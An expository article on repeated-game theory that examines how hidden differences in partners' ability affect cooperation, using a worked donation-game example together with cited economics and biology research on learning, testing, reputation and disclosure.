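# Cooperation in repeated games when partners' abilities are hidden

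## What does it mean for a partner's ability to be hidden?

Economists, biologists and psychologists use repeated games to study cooperation between self-interested agents. In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice many times, and each can respond to what the other did before. Whether they cooperate depends largely on what each expects to receive in later rounds, which depends on the partner's ability. Often nobody knows this ability in advance. A company with a new supplier, or a forager with a new hunting companion, learns how good the partner is mainly from what the partner delivers.

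An ability type is a lasting trait that determines what an agent can do or produce, rather than what it is willing to do. AI researchers call this capability. A partner's ability is hidden when an agent cannot observe this trait directly and has to rely on a belief, which is the probability it assigns to the partner having high ability.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

The basic game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess, they end up worse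 off than if both had stayed silent.

Silence is the cooperative move here. In general, to cooperate is to bear a cost that benefits the partner, and to defect is to withhold it. The donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (2023) takes as the most basic model of reciprocity, reduces this to two numbers: cooperating costs the giver c and brings the partner b, with b larger than c. An agent's payoff from one round is then:

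| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Agent defects | b | 0 |

Defecting saves an agent c whatever its partner does, so a self-interested agent defects in a single meeting. Two such agents get nothing, though they could have had b − c each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because the partner can base its later actions on what the agent does now. The effect depends on whether the agents know when the game will end. If they know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because there is no later round in which they could lose anything by not cooperating. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round 1. Most models avoid this argument, called backward induction, by leaving the end open, so that after every round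 there is some chance of another. That chance is the discount factor, δ, which can also be read as the weight an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, since the mathematics is nearly the same. The game lasts two rounds on average when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9.

Human subjects respond to δ in the direction the theory predicts. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more in repeated dilemmas than in single ones, and cooperated even more as the chance of another round rose.

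A player who uses grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for ever. John Nash described the strategy in his comments on a draft of a 1952 report about an early experiment. It is useful as a test because permanent defection is the heaviest punishment available to a player who can only cooperate or defect, though few real partners are so unforgiving. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), study groups whose members differ in ability and know one another's traits. They prove that full cooperation is possible in equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) if and only if grim trigger is an equilibrium. The test is less complete when traits are hidden. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, construct a case in which grim trigger does not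 support cooperation from the start, but the players can cooperate after a short period of signalling.

### A running example

Suppose cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives the partner a benefit of b = 4 if the agent has high ability, or b = 1.5 if the agent has low ability. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Take an agent whose partner uses grim trigger. If the agent cooperates in every round, it receives b − c each time. Later rounds count for δ, δ² and so on, and the total comes to (b − c)/(1 − δ). If the agent defects, it receives the full b in the current round, and from then on both sides defect and it gets nothing. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

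(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, and so

δb ≥ c.

The left side is what the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth today. The right side is what the agent saves by defecting now. The b in this condition is what the partner gives, and the agent's own ability does not appear in it.

To sustain cooperation, an agent needs a δ of at least 1/4 with a high-ability partner and 1/1.5, or about 0.67, with a low-ability one. If δ is 0.5, two high-ability agents can cooperate, since each gets 6 in total from continuing and only 4 from defecting. Two low-ability agents can't, because each gets 1 in total from continuing and 1.5 from defecting. In a mixed pair, the low-ability agent does better by continuing, because it receives 4 a round, but the high-ability agent receives only 1.5 a round and does better by defecting. Cooperation therefore fails,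 since the condition must hold for both agents.

An agent that cannot see its partner's ability is thus unsure of its own interest, because it does not know whether the threshold that applies to it is 0.25 or 0.67. It has only a belief about the partner's ability, which it updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose half of all agents have high ability, and a trial task goes well for 80% of high-ability agents and 40% of low-ability ones. Out of 100 agents, 40 with high ability and 20 with low ability will do well, so a good result raises the belief that the partner has high ability from 0.5 to 40/60, or about 0.67. Becoming certain of the partner's ability may make cooperation possible or end it, depending on δ.

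Even when δb ≥ c holds for both agents, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each expects the other to defect forever, neither has a reason to cooperate at any δ. According to the "folk theorem" of repeated games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, there is an equilibrium for any fraction of cooperative rounds, from none to all.

### Three meanings of ability

Hauser and colleagues note that most earlier models of reciprocity treat all individuals as alike. In work that allows for differences, "ability" and near-synonyms such as productivity, competence and quality refer to at least three different things.

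Ability can mean how much an agent's cooperation is worth, as in the running example. Hauser and colleagues model it as productivity in a public goods game. Each player puts part of an endowment into a common pot, each contribution grows by a factor specific to the contributor, and all players share the result equally. Their condition for cooperation has the same form as δb ≥ c. The others' future contributions must be worth at least what a player would save by keeping its endowment now.

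Unlike a giver in the running example, a contributor gets back a share of its own contribution, so a more productive player loses less by contributing. For two players with equal endowments and productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, a pairing from the paper's simulations, the formula requires a δ of about 0.08 from the more productive player and about 0.37 from the less productive one. The less able player is therefore more tempted to defect, whereas in the running example the more able player is. Because this depends on whether givers share in what they give, a finding from one kind of game may well reverse in the other.

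Ability can also mean whether an agent can cooperate at all. Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) describes a market in which "inept" firms can make only low effort, while "competent" firms choose between low and high. Similarly, biologists use the term "phenotypic defector" for an individual whose condition leaves it unable to cooperate, whatever strategy it has inherited. In the example's terms, such a partner's b is 0, so cooperating with it isn't worthwhile at any value of δ.

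Ability can also mean skill at playing the game itself, which includes remembering, planning ahead and avoiding mistakes. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) point out in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that reciprocity requires agents to keep track of past interactions and find the right response. People remember past interactions poorly, especially over long spans. In the simulations by Hauser and colleagues, players occasionally defect when they mean to cooperate. Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation under those conditions because a single mistake ends it for good, but a more forgiving rule, win-stay lose-shift, can. Players who follow it contribute everything in the first round and after any round in which all players contributed the same proportion, and otherwise contribute nothing.

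More skill of this kind does not always bring more cooperation. In a 100-round game, ideal reasoners defect in every round because they can work backward from the last one. Human players in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended games until the last few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites proofs that automata too simple to cooperate until just before the end and then defect can sustain frequent cooperation with one another. So a claim that more capable agents cooperate more, or that they cooperate less, is hard to assess unless it specifies which ability.

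### Ability and willingness

Psychologists who study how people choose partners divide a partner's value into willingness and ability. In *Children's Trait Inference and Partner Choice in a Cooperative Game* (2025), willingness covers generosity, fairness, loyalty and helpfulness, and ability covers skills, intelligence and access to resources. People seem to keep track of the two separately. *Multiple Reputations* (2024) treats competence separately from warmth and morality, and cites field studies of the Hadza in Tanzania, the Ache in Paraguay and the Chabu in Ethiopia in which visible strength or skill at hunting or farming made someone a more attractive partner. Economists' experiments have mostly studied how a player's own competence predicts that player's cooperation, although by δb ≥ c it is the partner's competence that should matter.

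Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, tested whether people choose partners for their ability or their willingness to give. They gave some online participants $2.50 and others $0.50, and let each send either half or a fifth of it to somebody else. A rich but stingy giver therefore sent $0.50, and a poor but fair one sent $0.25. Other participants saw what two givers had done and picked one to receive money from in the next game. When there was a 10% chance that the givers' wealth would switch, 49.5% of the 99 choosers picked the poor-fair giver and 37.3% picked the rich-stingy one, although the rich giver's expected gift was larger ($0.46 against $0.35). When the chance was 50%, the poor-fair giver's expected gift was larger, and 73.7% picked that giver.

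Raihani and Barclay conclude that choosers often put fairness ahead of wealth. The first result is weaker than this conclusion suggests, since a lead of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24), but it does show that many people did not simply choose the wealthier partner. Money that an experimenter hands out is an imperfect stand-in for ability because, unlike a lasting trait, it can change hands between games.

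Game theorists model willingness to cooperate in several ways. An agent may be kind, counting some of its partner's gain as its own. It may be committed to one strategy. For example, the honest types in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) cooperate with an opponent whose record is clear and defect against one who carries a stigma for an earlier defection. Agents may also differ in how patient they are.

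In Maor and Solan's model, the hidden trait is patience, measured by a player's discount factor δ. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Under grim trigger, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, which is enough to deter anyone with a δ of at least 1/3. But when each player's δ is private, a patient player may also defect because it thinks the partner is probably impatient, or because it thinks the partner thinks this of it, and so on without end. The more patient a player is, the less confident it needs to be that the partner will cooperate. A player with δ = 0.5 needs the chance of this to be at least one half, while a player with δ = 0.8 needs only one eighth.

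When a partner's ability is hidden, an agent does not know how much cooperation with that partner will be worth. This differs from uncertainty about the partner's patience, which leaves the agent unsure whether the partner will cooperate.

Willingness and ability are still linked, because the condition δb ≥ c makes one side's willingness to cooperate depend on the other side's ability. At δ = 0.5, the high-ability agent in the example refuses to cooperate with a low-ability partner but cooperates with a high-ability one, even though its own character is the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the refusal might attribute it to selfishness.

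How an agent wants to be seen also depends on which trait is hidden. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation in Markets* (2024), a competent firm among inept ones wants separation, so it acts differently from them to let customers tell it apart. In models where some agents are committed to good conduct, an ordinary agent wants pooling, so it imitates the committed agents to remain indistinguishable from them. When there are several levels of ability, an agent can want both to separate from those below it and to pool with those above.

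The main practical reason to distinguish ability from willingness is that a threat of punishment can change an agent's behavior only if the agent is able to act differently. Take a competent agent with δ = 0.5 that receives 4 a round. Under grim trigger, it gets 4 from defecting and 6 from cooperating, so the threat gives it a reason to cooperate. An inept agent in the same position receives 4 once and then nothing, and it would have acted the same way without the threat. Nor can a threat raise the value of a low-ability agent's help from 1.5 to 4. The partner may still be right to stop helping an inept agent, but only to avoid losing 1 a round for nothing in return.

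Some unwilling agents do not respond to threats either. An agent with δ = 0.2 and a high-ability partner defects despite grim trigger, because δb is 0.8, which is less than the cost of 1. It would cooperate with a partner whose help was worth 5 or more. Higher stakes can therefore change an impatient agent's behavior, but not an inept agent's. An agent committed to always defecting is able to cooperate, but no threat will change its behavior, and a partner who sees only its play cannot tell it from an inept agent.

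## How does a partner's ability come to light during play?

An agent's ability shows only in the results of using it. In the running example, a partner that cooperates delivers a benefit of either 4 or 1.5, so a single act of cooperation reveals its type. A partner that defects delivers nothing, whatever its ability. In Jung's model of partner choice, too, only positive cooperation reveals a type.

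A defection can still be indirect evidence about ability if one type has more reason to defect than the other. In the running example neither does, because an agent's own ability does not appear in δb ≥ c, so a belief of 0.5 stays at 0.5 after a defection. In a public goods game, where a less productive player loses more by contributing, a defection should lower the belief. For example, if 20% of high-ability agents and 60% of low-ability ones defected in the first round, one defection would lower the belief from 0.5 to 0.25.

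In the running example, a defection is better evidence of what the defector thinks of its partner than of the defector's own ability. At δ = 0.5, an agent has reason to defect if it believes its partner has low ability. The partner may then learn something about its own reputation but nothing about the defector's ability.

### Learning from noisy results

Results are seldom as clear as 4 or 1.5. A skilled hunter sometimes comes home with nothing, and an unskilled one sometimes gets lucky. To illustrate, suppose that an agent's help either succeeds or fails. A high-ability agent that tries succeeds with probability 0.9, a low-ability agent succeeds with probability 0.4, and the partner starts with a belief of 0.5. (These figures, like those of the running example, are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the belief after one success is

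(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

After one failure it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14. Three successes in a row raise it to 0.92.

A failure moves the belief much further than a success does, because high-ability agents seldom fail. Each success multiplies the odds of high ability (the probability of high ability divided by the probability of low ability) by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each failure divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If an agent fails once and then succeeds twice, the belief recovers only to 0.46. A third success raises it to 0.65, above the starting point.

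Luck matters less as the number of rounds grows. In ten rounds, a high-ability agent that tries can expect nine successes and one failure. After that record, the belief that an agent has high ability is 0.996.

### When poor results may reflect low effort

These calculations assume that high-ability agents try, but how much an observer can learn about ability depends on how much effort it expects. Suppose that a high-ability agent that shirks succeeds only 40% of the time, just like a low-ability one. If observers expect every high-ability agent to shirk, neither a success nor a failure changes their belief, because they expect the same results from both types. If they expect a high-ability agent to try half the time, its expected success rate is 0.65. One success then raises the belief to 0.62, and one failure lowers it to 0.37.

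An observer with a wrong belief about agents' effort can become very confident in a false conclusion about their ability. For example, if a high-ability agent shirks in ten rounds and succeeds in four of them, an observer who is sure that high-ability agents always try will put the chance that this agent has high ability at about 1 in 1,800. More rounds with similar results will strengthen the error.

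The opposite mistake is easier to correct. An observer who expects only shirking should be surprised by nine successes in ten rounds, since an agent with a success rate of 0.4 does that well in fewer than two of every thousand ten-round runs. The observer should conclude that this agent has high ability and is trying. A long run of good results is therefore evidence of both ability and effort, while a long run of poor ones doesn't show which of the two is missing.

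Economists have mostly studied this problem in employment, where an employer sees output but not effort. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) traces the literature on such "career concerns" to Holmström.

### Testing a partner on purpose

An agent can test its partner with a task, as an employer does in a job interview, instead of waiting for the partner's results. Deb and Stewart model an examiner who sets a series of tasks and then passes or fails the candidate. The candidate knows its own ability, wants to pass, and chooses an effort level that the examiner cannot see. If it makes no effort on a task, it is sure to fail that task.

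Because anyone can fail on purpose, the examiner learns something from a task only if success improves the candidate's chance of passing. This can rule out the task that a statistician would choose. In one of Deb and Stewart's examples, the examiner wants to pass two kinds of candidate and fail a third:

| Candidate | Share of all candidates | Success rate on task 1 | Success rate on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
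| Good, kind A | 30% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Good, kind B | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Task 1 is more informative than task 2, in the sense that adding random noise to its results can reproduce those of task 2. But if 1,000 candidates all try their best on task 1, 190 good ones and 200 bad ones succeed, while 310 good ones and 300 bad ones fail. The examiner would have to pass those who fail, and once candidates know this, they all fail deliberately. On task 2, 205 good candidates and 200 bad ones succeed. The examiner can pass those who succeed, so everyone has a reason to try, and the examiner does slightly better than with no information.

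The problem arises because the bad candidates are better than some good ones at each task. Deb and Stewart prove that if good candidates do at least as well as bad ones on every task, and one task is more informative than the rest, the examiner should set that task every time and pass candidates whose number of successes exceeds a cutoff. Candidates then do best by trying hard throughout.

However, there may be no single most informative task. A task counts as more informative under this condition only if a success on it raises the odds of high ability by more and a failure lowers them by more. The task with success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 beats one with rates of 0.8 and 0.4 on both counts. It does not beat a hard task at which high-ability agents succeed half the time and low-ability agents a tenth of the time. A success on the hard task multiplies the odds by 5, compared with 2.25 for the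 first task, but a failure divides them by only 1.8, compared with 6. The hard task is therefore better for confirming high ability and worse for detecting its absence.

When later tasks depend on earlier results, candidates have another reason to fail on purpose. Deb and Stewart give the example of an interviewee who feigns ignorance on one question to avoid follow-up questions that would hurt their chances more.

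Their main result also assumes that effort does not lower a candidate's payoff and that every candidate wants to pass. Both assumptions often fail for partners in a repeated game. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c, and others may ask more of an agent with a reputation for high ability. Deb and Stewart show that the most informative task may not be the best one when some types would rather fail.

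### Reports of dealings with others

An agent can also learn from what its partner did for others. In the numerical example, three truthful reports of success count as much as three successes the agent saw itself, and they raise its belief to 0.92, provided that the partner tried equally hard each time. If all three reports describe the same success, they count as only one, and the belief should be 0.69.

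The best theory of such reports concerns conduct. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) ask what strangers need to know about each other's past play for cooperation to last. In their model, agents from a large population meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma together. Before playing, each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past interactions. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. Defecting therefore gains an agent g against a cooperator and l against a defector. Almost all agents are patient and self-interested, but a few follow a fixed strategy regardless of their payoff.

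Those few agents make a large difference. Without them, many strategies can support full cooperation. With them, the outcome depends on the payoffs and on what the sample shows. For samples of at least two dealings, Heller and Mohlin prove the following:

| What an agent sees of each past dealing | When full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | If g < l, but not if g > l |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | If g < (l + 1)/2, but not if g > (l + 1)/2 |
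| Both sides' actions | If g < (l + 1)/2, but not if g > (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | Always |

Universal defection remains an equilibrium in all four cases.

In the first row, an agent with many defections on its record is likely to defect again. If g is larger than l, an agent gains most by defecting against likely cooperators, so self-interested agents have the least reason to defect against those with bad records. Nobody punishes defectors, and an agent that always defects does better than the rest. If l is larger than g, agents have reason to punish bad records. They cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and defect against one who shows two or more. After a single defection, some punish and some do not.

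Heller and Mohlin give an example with g = 1 and l = 3, in which each agent sees two of its partner's past actions and the agents with a fixed strategy choose at random. If an agent sees one defection, the chance that its partner is a fixed-strategy agent is only a third. The other two thirds of such records belong to ordinary agents who defected because their own partners had bad records.

This ambiguity explains why seeing both sides' actions can be worse than seeing less. When g is above (l + 1)/2, future partners must punish a defection more than half the time to deter it. Punishment is then so common that an agent seen defecting against a cooperator is more likely to be an ordinary punisher than a habitual defector. Others no longer have a reason to punish that agent, so defection is not deterred. The arrangement in the last row of the table avoids this problem because observers can't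 see what an agent did to defectors, so punishing them doesn't affect its record.

In the donation game, g = l. If we rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, both g and l equal c/(b − c), and the condition g < (l + 1)/2 becomes b > 2c. With the running example's numbers, a population in which everyone's help is worth 4 could cooperate if agents saw only whether past dealings had gone well for both sides, but one in which everyone's help is worth 1.5 could not, however patient its members. If agents see only the partner's actions, full cooperation is still an equilibrium when g = l, but Heller and Mohlin note that it fails a stricter test because a small group of agents who deviate together can upset it.

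In this model, everyone's cooperation is worth the same, and an agent's record shows whether it cooperated, not how good its help was. The results do not apply directly to records of ability, because an inept agent cannot improve such a record.

### From private learning to common knowledge

The last channel is disclosure from outside the game. An employer may publish test scores, or an experimenter may tell players how their partners did on a quiz. A score is only evidence of ability, because a candidate who did not try can get a bad one. But a public score has an advantage over private experience, because each agent knows that the other has seen it.

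Cooperation can depend on what each agent thinks the other believes. Two high-ability agents, A and B, with δ = 0.5 can sustain cooperation if each knows the other's ability. Suppose A has learned B's type but suspects that B still thinks A has low ability. B would then expect only 1.5 a round from A and would do better to defect. Expecting this, A has no reason to cooperate either, even though A is right about B's ability and cooperation would benefit both.

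The two agents need something close to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Noisy evidence never makes anyone certain, so economists use a weaker notion. A fact is common q-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least q, everyone gives a probability of at least q to everyone doing so, and so on. Agents commonly learn a fact if, for every q below 1, it almost surely becomes common q-belief in the long run.

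Private learning often leads to common learning without any announcement. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, study two agents who each receive a series of private signals about the same unknown quantity. They prove that if each signal can take only finitely many values and the signals are drawn independently over time from an unchanging distribution, agents who learn the truth individually also learn it commonly. Common learning need not take much longer than individual learning. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Learning Efficiency of Multiagent Information Structures*, find that uncertainty about other people's beliefs vanishes faster than uncertainty about the fact itself.

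Common learning can fail even when each agent learns the truth, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example with infinitely many possible signals. Common learning is also limited if some agents cannot tell certain possibilities apart, however long they watch. *Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) gives an example with four possibilities. We can think of these as ability levels 1 to 4 for a newcomer whom A and B are both watching. A cannot distinguish level 1 from level 2, and B cannot distinguish level 1 from level 3. If the true level is 2, B learns this, while A learns only that it is 1 or 2. Both have ruled out level 3, but A thinks the level may be 1, in which case B would still consider level 3 possible. They therefore commonly learn only that the newcomer is not at level 4.

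In these models the agents only watch. In a repeated game their actions affect what they and others see, and an agent may act so as to mislead its partner. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) extend the analysis to this case in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*. Their players do not know some fixed fact about the world that affects their payoffs, such as how profitable a joint project is, and they start with the same beliefs about it. They see each other's actions perfectly and receive noisy private signals. Sugaya and Yamamoto prove a folk theorem for players with δ close to 1. In equilibrium, the players can get nearly any payoffs that would be possible if they knew the fact from the start, including those of full cooperation, and they commonly learn the fact. The published proof covers two players and two possible states of the world, and an earlier working paper covers the general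 case and the proof of common learning.

In this equilibrium, the players divide the game into long blocks. Each player spends T rounds gathering signals and forming a conclusion, and then both report their conclusions through their choice of actions. They act on those conclusions for T² rounds, then spend another 4T rounds reporting their signals in detail. With T = 100, learning and reporting take up 601 of 10,601 rounds, which reduces patient players' payoffs only slightly. If the players report truthfully, their private evidence becomes public. Sugaya and Yamamoto give them a reason to do so by assuming that the two players' signals are correlated. Each player can then use their own signals to judge whether the other's report is plausible, and is more likely to punish an implausible one in the next block.

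Sugaya and Yamamoto's results cover some cases of hidden ability, since the unknown fact could be how productive two agents are together. They note that the results extend to players who begin with private information, which matters because agents often know their own ability. But they assume that no player can stop another from learning. In the donation game, an agent can prevent its partner from learning its ability by defecting, since the partner then receives nothing whether the agent's ability is high or low. A high-ability agent can also hide its ability by shirking until its success rate falls to 0.4. Without this assumption the folk theorem can fail, because a player may be able to guarantee itself a significantly better payoff by keeping its opponents ignorant.

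## Does revealing ability help or harm cooperation?

Revealing ability can help or harm cooperation. An agent has more reason to cooperate when it sees evidence that its partner has high ability. Evidence of low ability weakens that reason and may end cooperation.

The running example shows when each effect is larger. Agents meet in random pairs that stay together, δ is 0.5, half of all agents have high ability, and each agent knows its own ability. As before, the numbers are invented and the results are only illustrative. A pair "can cooperate" if there is an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate in every round.

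### Four versions of the running example

Suppose agents never learn their partners' abilities. Each agent sees whether its partner cooperated but not how much the help was worth, perhaps because it receives the benefits from many sources as a single sum. It expects help worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 a round. The condition δb ≥ c then requires δ to be at least 1/2.75, or about 0.36, so every pair can cooperate, including two low-ability agents. Each agent expects a total of 3.5 from continuing to cooperate and 2.75 from defecting.

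If test scores reveal everyone's ability before the first round, only pairs in which both agents have high ability can cooperate, and these are 25% of all pairs.

High-ability agents also lose from this disclosure. They expect 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 a round when ability is unknown, but an average of 1.5 when it is known, because they then get 3 a round if the partner also has high ability and nothing otherwise.

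Suppose there are no test scores, but agents can see what each act of help is worth. An agent's first cooperative act then reveals its type. A low-ability agent that cooperates in round 1 gives up 1, and its partner stops cooperating after seeing what the help was worth. The low-ability agent foresees this and defects in round 1 instead.

A high-ability agent has to decide whether to open with cooperation anyway. Let p be the share of high-ability agents. If it cooperates, it gets a total of 6 with a high-ability partner and −1 with a low-ability one. If it defects, it gets 4 once from a high-ability partner, which then takes it for a low-ability agent and stops cooperating. Opening with cooperation is worthwhile when

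6p − (1 − p) ≥ 4p,

which means p ≥ 1/3. With half of all agents of high ability, the high-ability pairs therefore still cooperate from the start. In mixed pairs, the high-ability agent helps once and gets nothing back.

In the last version, nobody can see what single acts are worth, but after each round there is a chance q that both agents' abilities become public. A low-ability agent loses all cooperation when this happens, so it cooperates beforehand only if

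δ(1 − q) × 2.75 ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.5, low-ability agents are willing to cooperate only if q is at most about 0.27. High-ability agents expect more from future rounds, because they may learn that their partner also has high ability, so they are willing to cooperate at any q if low-ability agents do. If q is above 0.27, the prospect of disclosure makes low-ability agents defect in round 1, before any ability has been disclosed, and the outcome is the same as when the first cooperative act reveals ability.

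| How ability becomes known | Pairs that can cooperate | Expected total for a high-ability agent | Expected total for a low-ability agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | All | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Before round 1 | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| Through the first cooperative act | 25% | 2.5 | 2 |
| By chance, with q = 0.2 | All at first, then 25% | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Low-ability agents do better when play reveals ability than when a test does, because some of them receive one round of help before their partner finds out that their ability is low. High-ability agents prefer the test because it spares them from giving that help.

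### When ignorance is worse

Whether revealing ability helps cooperation depends on how common high ability is. If only 10% of agents have high ability, an unknown partner's help is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.75 on average. The required δ rises to 0.57, and no pair can cooperate while abilities are hidden. If abilities are known from the start, two high-ability agents can still cooperate. Disclosure therefore helps in this case, although only 1% of randomly matched pairs have two high-ability agents.

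At δ = 0.5, an unknown partner's help must be worth at least 2 on average, which requires at least 20% of agents to have high ability. When that share is between 20% and one third, learning through play supports less cooperation than either learning nothing or disclosing ability in advance. At 25%, for example, every pair can cooperate if nobody learns anything, and about 6% can if a test reveals ability in advance. If agents learn only from the first cooperative act, no pair cooperates from the start, because high-ability agents are too rare for anyone to risk cooperating first.

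Patience matters in the same way. With half of all agents of high ability, the pairs that can cooperate are:

| δ | Ability never learned | Ability known from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None | None |
| 0.25 to 0.36 | None | High-ability pairs |
| 0.36 to 0.67 | All | High-ability pairs |
| Above 0.67 | All | All |

The running example's δ of 0.5 lies in the only band where disclosure does harm.

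### Payments between unequal partners

In a mixed pair, the low-ability agent gains much more from cooperation than its partner does, so it can afford to pay the partner to continue. Suppose it pays an amount t in every round, when both choose whether to cooperate, and that a missed payment counts as a defection.

Suppose the low-ability agent pays the high-ability agent t each round. The high-ability agent then gets 0.5 + t a round from continuing to cooperate. At δ = 0.5, that totals 2(0.5 + t), compared with 1.5 + t from defecting, so it continues if t is at least 0.5. The low-ability agent gets a total of 2(3 − t) from continuing and 4 from defecting without paying, so it continues if t is at most 1. Any payment from 0.5 to 1 therefore restores cooperation. At t = 0.75, the high-ability agent gets 1.25 a round and the low-ability agent gets 2.25.

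With such payments, 75% of pairs can cooperate even though everyone's ability is known. Two low-ability agents still can't, because each would need to receive 2 a round and together they produce only 3.

Payments can also stop low-ability agents from hiding their type. Suppose everyone cooperates in round 1, abilities become visible, and mixed pairs then continue with a payment of 0.75. A low-ability agent has an even chance of a high-ability partner, and continuing with that partner is worth 4.5 from round 2 on. Discounted to round 1, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.5, or about 1.13, which exceeds the cost of 1. Low-ability agents therefore cooperate in round 1 and reveal their type.

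Agents can agree to help unequally instead of making payments. Suppose the low-ability agent must cooperate in every round, while the high-ability agent must cooperate only if a coin toss that both agents see comes up heads. Each agent then has an expected payoff of 1 per round, which at δ = 0.5 is just enough reason for both to continue. So disclosure ends cooperation in mixed pairs only if the agents can neither make payments nor agree that one of them will help less often.

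In *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Fong and Surti (2009) study payments between players who differ in patience, and work out the best equilibrium payoffs for every combination of discount factors. They find that when both players are patient enough, the pair cooperates fully and the less patient player repeatedly pays the more patient one. In their model the payer is the player more tempted to defect, whereas in the running example it is the one less tempted. If the players' discount factors are far enough apart, the best equilibrium may involve less than full cooperation even with payments, and even when full cooperation would give the pair the largest total payoff.

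### What the example assumes

The example assumes that an agent's own ability does not affect its temptation to defect. Ability does affect this temptation in the public goods game that Hauser and colleagues study, because contributors get back part of what they give. With the productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 used earlier, a less productive player needs a δ of about 0.37 to cooperate if it knows its partner is more productive, and about 0.44 if it thinks both types are equally likely. At δ = 0.4, disclosure would make cooperation possible in mixed pairs, whereas in the running example it prevents cooperation in those pairs. The more productive player is hardly tempted to defect against either type, so learning that its partner is less productive does not change its behavior.

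The example also assumes that even low-ability help is worth more than the helper gives up to provide it. If it were worth only 0.5, the average value of help would still be 2.25, and agents who didn't know each other's ability could keep cooperating at δ = 0.5. But two low-ability agents paired together would each give up 1 per round to receive 0.5. Disclosing their abilities would end that cooperation and leave both better off.

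The example assumes that agents care only about average payoffs and that pairs are permanent. A risk-averse agent would value an even chance of 4 or 1.5 at less than 2.75, so not knowing a partner's ability would support cooperation less well. If agents could change partners, they could also use information about ability to decide whether to leave and look for a more able partner.

### Knowing the stakes in other models

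In game theory, whether more information helps depends on what the information is about. *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures* (2023) reports as well established that in repeated games with noisy public evidence about actions, better evidence enlarges the set of possible equilibrium payoffs, whatever the discount factor. Better evidence lets players punish defections more accurately. The result does not always hold when the game itself changes from round to round.

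Information about future stakes can have the opposite effect. Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studies players who face a changing series of games and receive public signals about future ones. He finds that under a condition on how payoffs curve, better signals never add to the set of symmetric equilibrium payoffs and may shrink it. The running example gives an intuition for such a result: players who don't know whether the next rounds will be valuable respond to their average value, while informed players stop cooperating when they learn that little is at stake.

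Information looks more helpful to cooperation in evolutionary simulations. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) simulates populations in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but its benefit is larger in one state of the environment than in the other, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. The paper compares populations whose players know the current state with populations whose players do not.

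In one of their games, the benefit of cooperation is 1.8 in the better state and 1.3 in the worse one. Any defection in the better state sends the players to the worse state for one round. Informed populations learn to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defect. Informed players can use a version of win-stay lose-shift that depends on the state. This version is stable if twice the higher benefit minus the lower one is at least 2, and here the result is 2.3. Uninformed players can use only the ordinary version, which requires the higher benefit to be more than 2, and here it is 1.8.

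If the game is changed slightly, so that players can leave the worse state only when at least one of them cooperates, the ranking reverses and uninformed populations cooperate more than informed ones. But among the 64 games in which the players' actions fully determine the next state, Kleshnina and colleagues find only two where ignorance can bring a sizeable benefit. They also examine 46,656 games in which chance can also affect the next state, and information helps in most of them.

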